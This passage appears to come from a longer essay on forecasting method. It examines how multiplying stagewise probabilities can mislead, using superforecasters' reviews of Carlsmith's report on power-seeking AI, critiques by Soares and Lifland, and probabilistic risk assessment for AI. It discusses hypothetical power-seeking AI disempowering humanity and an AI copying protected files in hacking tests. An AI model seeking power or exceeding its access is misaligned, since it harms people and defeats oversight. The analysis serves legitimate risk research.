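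In May 2023, the superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for the individual premises. At first sight, this is the kind of gap the multiple-stage fallacy would produce.

### Why multiplied medians can mislead

A median of products needn't equal the product of medians, even when every forecaster multiplies perfectly. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal forecast an event with two steps:

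| | First step | Second step, given the first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Cal | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 8% |

Multiplying the two median steps gives 25%, three times the median product. Now suppose they give different answers:

| | First step | Second step, given the first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 20% | 18% |
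| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

In the second table, the median steps multiply to 4%, less than a quarter of the median product. Everyone in both tables is consistent. If the three people report their products as their overall judgments, the second table has the same kind of gap as the superforecasters' May 2023 results, even though nobody's answers are biased.

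In the first round of the superforecaster review, in September 2022, the medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9%, which is higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen by about three-quarters and the overall estimate had roughly tripled, so the gap was in the opposite direction. If the May gap is evidence that splitting an event into stages lowers estimates, then the September gap is evidence that it raises them.

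In Carlsmith's public spreadsheet of the first-round answers, 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's own numbers and taking the median of the results gives about 0.14%, so multiplying the medians for each premise overstated the typical product by a factor of about six. This is probably because people disagreed about which premises were weakest. One expert gave 100% to both incentives and alignment difficulty but 0.001% to high-impact failures. One non-expert gave high-impact failures 60%, but alignment difficulty only 5% and disempowerment 1%. Very low answers like these make a person's product tiny but barely affect the median for each premise.

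The same calculation isn't possible for May 2023 because the spreadsheet gives only the medians for that round. It's therefore unclear from the gap between 1% and 0.2% whether the superforecasters' products were lower than their overall judgments. Carlsmith reports both figures in a footnote and doesn't treat the difference as a bias.

### Each forecaster's product and overall figure

A fair test has to compare two answers from the same person. The survey asked for this comparison in its last section, which described the multiple-stage fallacy and then asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different result from estimating the whole directly, and "If so, in what direction?" The superforecasters replied in written reviews, 17 of which are public.

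The spreadsheet also lists an overall figure for most of them, which can be compared with the product of their six answers. This counts only the listed figures, and a person may have said more in their written answer.

| Overall figure in the first round | Superforecasters |
|---|---|
| About the same as the product | 13 |
| Higher than the product | 3 |
| Lower than the product | 1 |
| No clear comparison | 4 |

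The last row covers one person who skipped a premise, one who wrote only "Less than 1%", one who gave two overall answers ("20% or around 0%"), and one whose entries are averages of two sets of forecasts based on different definitions.

Three people gave overall figures higher than the product and one gave a lower figure, which is far too few people to establish a direction. The 13 matches matter more, because many are close enough to suggest that these people simply multiplied. One gave an overall figure of 0.04% when the product was 0.041%, and another gave 0.8% when the product was 0.80%. An overall figure calculated from the steps can't be used to detect bias in them.

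The same thing happened with the reviewers Carlsmith had consulted earlier, mostly philosophers and AI researchers. Nine gave figures for all six premises, and eight of those gave an overall probability close to the product of the six. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%.

The four superforecasters whose figures clearly differed were:

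| Superforecaster | Product | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The gaps for the two experts are very large. Expert 4 gave 5% both for disempowerment and overall, and Expert 9 gave 15% for both. Perhaps they estimated the total probability of disempowerment, when the question was about its probability if the first four premises were true. Multiplying their answers would then count their doubts about the earlier premises twice.

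The footbridge plan shows how much damage this can do. A forecaster who misread its questions would write down the running totals of 80%, 56% and 28% instead of the conditional probabilities, and anyone who multiplied them would get:

0.80 × 0.56 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13

That is less than half of the correct 28%, although her beliefs about the bridge are the same as before. In the health survey, people may have answered a question about a compound event as if it were conditional. The misreading here would be the reverse, answering a conditional question as if it were about a compound event. We can't confirm this from the spreadsheet, and expert 4's answers to the early premises don't look like running totals, since the figure for incentives is higher than the one for timelines. But a survey could easily catch the problem by showing people their running total after each step and asking whether they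 believe it.

### What a list of conditional steps guarantees

Superforecasters who fill in Carlsmith's questionnaire see all six premises at once, as in joint evaluation, but they estimate the probability of only the first component on its own. Their other estimates are conditional on the earlier premises. For example, they estimate the probability of disempowerment given the first four premises, but the component of the catastrophe is disempowerment itself, and they don't have to estimate its unconditional probability.

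Multiplying the probabilities guarantees that the result can't exceed the running product at any earlier step. For the May 2023 medians, the running product goes from 80% to 72%, 42%, 10%, 0.5% and 0.2%. Someone who multiplies and gets a 10% chance that the first four premises all hold can't end up with a 12% chance that all six do.

As the heart attack figures showed, though, the product can still exceed what the same person would say about a later event alone. Take a forecaster who gives the May 2023 medians for the first four premises:

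0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 ≈ 0.104

She has put a probability of about 10% on a compound event in which APS systems become feasible, incentives to build them are strong, alignment is difficult, and deployed systems then do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. Suppose a different questionnaire had asked her only for the probability that power-seeking APS systems would do that much damage by 2070, and she had said 6%. The second event includes every case of the first, plus any in which the damage happened even though alignment was easy or incentives were weak. Giving it a lower probability than the first therefore breaks the conjunction rule.

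This conflict would be easy to miss because each of her steps is reasonable by itself and the running product falls every time, as it should. The four steps describe how the damage comes about, and each makes the next seem natural, much as the invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break easier to imagine for the forecasters in Istanbul. She may not have thought of that sequence if asked only about the damage. To find the conflict, a survey needs a separate question about the damage, ideally placed before the list of premises so that they haven't yet suggested the sequence to her.

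Reversing the order of the steps would prevent this particular conflict, but few people could say how likely it is that alignment was difficult given that the damage had already happened.

### Which number is wrong?

Suppose a forecaster's six answers multiply to 1%, but she says 5% when asked directly about the same event. At least one of her numbers has to change, and the gap doesn't show which.

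Her direct estimate of 5% may be too high. A catastrophe with six named stages makes a vivid story, and people who judged chains of spinners directly gave estimates well above the right answer. The 1% from her stage-by-stage answers may also be too low, if she didn't raise her later answers enough after assuming that the earlier premises were true. Either error would widen the gap, and she could be making both, so critics of either method can cite her answers.

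A third possibility is that the two numbers refer to different events. Her 5% might include AI catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, such as one caused by a system that somebody built out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. The survey's wording limits the direct estimate to catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true", but a hurried forecaster could still include other catastrophes.

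Asking her to reconsider the steps probably won't settle the matter. If her six answers were equal, each would be about 46%, and raising each to 61% would turn the 1% into 5%. Few people can tell whether an unprecedented event deserves 46% or 61%, so she could either adjust the steps or give up the 5%, and feel equally comfortable with either result. For the May 2023 medians, raising disempowerment alone from 5% to 24% would close the gap. Raising the last premise alone wouldn't, since even at 100% the product would be only 0.5%.

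In the marble experiments, the researchers knew what was in the boxes and could tell which estimate was closer. For AI catastrophe, some of the early premises can be checked well before 2070, and forecasters who turn out to have given those premises much too low a probability would have reason to distrust the overall probabilities they got by multiplying. The damage in the fourth premise would also be visible if it happened. But the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes mainly from the premises about disempowerment and what counts as a catastrophe, and no early result bears directly on those.

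A match between the two numbers isn't good evidence of accuracy either. A forecaster who multiplies first may anchor her direct estimate on the product, and many of the 21 seem to have copied it. A survey could reduce this anchoring by asking half of the group for the probability of the whole event first. Comparing their direct estimates with the other half's would show how much the steps had influenced the overall judgment, but not whether they had improved it.

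### Soares on the shape of the argument

Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but thought this number much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. It has three premises: APS systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. His answers were:

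0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Soares thought even this was probably too low, partly because he had answered quickly and might have committed the multiple-stage fallacy himself. The two men disagreed about AI as well as method. Soares expected APS systems sooner and doubted that the world would respond well to warnings.

He objects that listing the requirements for catastrophe lowers the estimate whatever the topic. If people tend to put uncertain steps near 50%, six steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%. He therefore considers the shorter list an improvement but not a solution. He recommends also listing everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, and then reconciling the two lists.

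Suppose a forecaster lists three requirements for catastrophe and three for survival, and gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones on its list are met. Catastrophe and survival then each have a 12.5% chance. These should add up to 100% but add up to only 25%, so there is a mistake somewhere. The forecaster could not have seen this from either list alone, and writing both takes little effort.

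This argument works only if every item on each list is a requirement. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without some of the things on the survival list. For example, a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve the alignment problem if it turns out to be fairly easy. If survival doesn't need all three things, multiplying their probabilities gives a figure that is too low, which explains part of the missing 75%. He also noted that some events do require several unlikely things, such as being struck by lightning while winning the lottery. Listing requirements for such an event not to happen would be no reason to raise the low probability that multiplication gives it.

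Carlsmith thought that the core of the AI argument had at least two or three separate parts. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard enough to matter, and people have to fail at it. Reasonable people could be unsure about each for different reasons. He also thought that his six premises covered most of the danger, because catastrophes in which incentives were weak, or in which alignment was easy and people failed anyway, seemed to him to make up well under half of the total.

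In the same exchange he looked for facts that might link the premises and so justify higher probabilities for the later ones. He considered that AI might improve very fast and that civilization might be generally incompetent. He found it harder to see why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive. But the two can still be linked in a forecaster's mind, as the shares were for the investor who kept losing to the market. If a pessimist turns out to be right about the date, the forecaster has some reason to trust his opinion on alignment too.

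### Lifland's many developers

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, objected more specifically that the framing of the questions encourages people to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. But safety may require that none of the many organizations able to build such systems ever deploys a dangerous one.

Suppose 20 developers each have a 3% chance of deploying a system that causes a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is:

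1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

A reader who pictures a single developer will find 3% natural and 46% absurdly high. Lifland thought very high probabilities might be justified for some of the premises for this reason, but that people would avoid them because such numbers feel overconfident. The 46% figure assumes that the developers' outcomes are independent. If all 20 use the same methods, they may well succeed or fail together, and the total could be much closer to 3%.

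Lifland still used Carlsmith's premises, and his answers multiply to 30%:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.30

He put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by any route, including routes outside the six premises, at 35–40%. His figure shows that using the questionnaire doesn't have to lead to a tiny estimate. The reviewers who used it gave estimates from far below 1% to 65%, and most of that range must come from differences in their beliefs about AI.

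Carlsmith accepted that the report could say more about the need for a situation in which nobody deploys a dangerous system. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other matters, including people misusing safe AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that a forecaster could consider only obvious catastrophes and still ask what would reliably prevent them.

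Carlsmith replied to the broader charge that splitting a claim into stages is misleading. He said that leaving the claim whole can also mislead, because it can obscure how much the claim requires. Someone who gives 50% to "AI will take over by 2070" may not have noticed that this requires the technology to exist, people to deploy it, and every attempt at correction to fail. This seems right, and it is a good reason to write the premises down, but not a reason to prefer the product of their probabilities to a direct estimate when the two differ. Someone can read the list to understand what she is estimating, and then give a direct estimate informed by it.

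The superforecasters also answered two extra questions that form a shorter chain. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Their product is 2.4%, more than ten times the 0.2% from the six premises. Soares would expect a shorter chain to give a higher number, but the comparison supports him only weakly, because this chain also allows 130 more years for the catastrophe, doesn't require the same premises, and again multiplies medians. Carlsmith also finds it odd that the group gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. The definitions differ, so the two figures could both be right, though he wonders whether the definitions differ enough.

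Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response to the review. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions with distant deadlines, where their record is less proven.

### Risk assessments built from pathways

For decades, engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of events that could damage a nuclear reactor's core and to estimate how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors start from features of a system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They record their assumptions and evidence, and place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands. A software tool then combines the results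 into a report card.

The total on that card is a calculation. The assessor doesn't have to give a separate overall judgment, so the card by itself can't show whether her estimates for individual risks agree with what she believes about the system as a whole. Asking her before the assessment begins how likely the system is to cause any severe harm would make the comparison possible. To test a stagewise product, she would also need to judge the whole pathway separately from its steps.

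The bands also make such a test harder, because they can hide a conjunction effect. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, for example a factor of ten wide, because there is too little history to support precise figures. That is sensible for communicating uncertainty. But a band from 0.1% to 1% contains both of the Istanbul estimates for a break in diplomatic relations, with and without an invasion of Poland, so the two would look equally likely on a report card.

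Multiplying bands also widens them quickly. Three steps that each fall between 10% and 100% have a product anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Overall judgments of 2% and 60% would both fit those bands, so the assessor would almost never discover a conflict. Precise numbers for each step would imply more knowledge than she has, but she could use them to check her own consistency and publish only the bands.

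Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, nuclear engineers can often use known failure rates for pumps, valves and generators. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems don't divide neatly into parts like these, and that they may fail in ways no assessor had listed. The second problem is a more serious form of the missing-routes problem, because an update to the model can make even a complete list of pathways incomplete.

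Some steps can still be measured. One of the examples in the framework is an AI system that gains unauthorized access to sensitive information, where assessors can combine theoretical lines of attack with tests of actual exploits. Suppose testers let a system attack 100 practice networks. It gets into 40 of them, and it copies the protected files from 10 of those 40. The stagewise product is then:

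0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

It has to equal the share of all networks from which the system copied files, because both come from the same count. The 25% already includes the effect of whatever made the first 40 networks easier to attack. A full model of cyber misuse would need further steps that no test can measure, such as how many criminals would try the attack and how much damage the stolen files would do. For those, the assessor has to rely on judgment, as Carlsmith's reviewers did, and it would be worth asking her for the probability of the whole event before she sees the steps.
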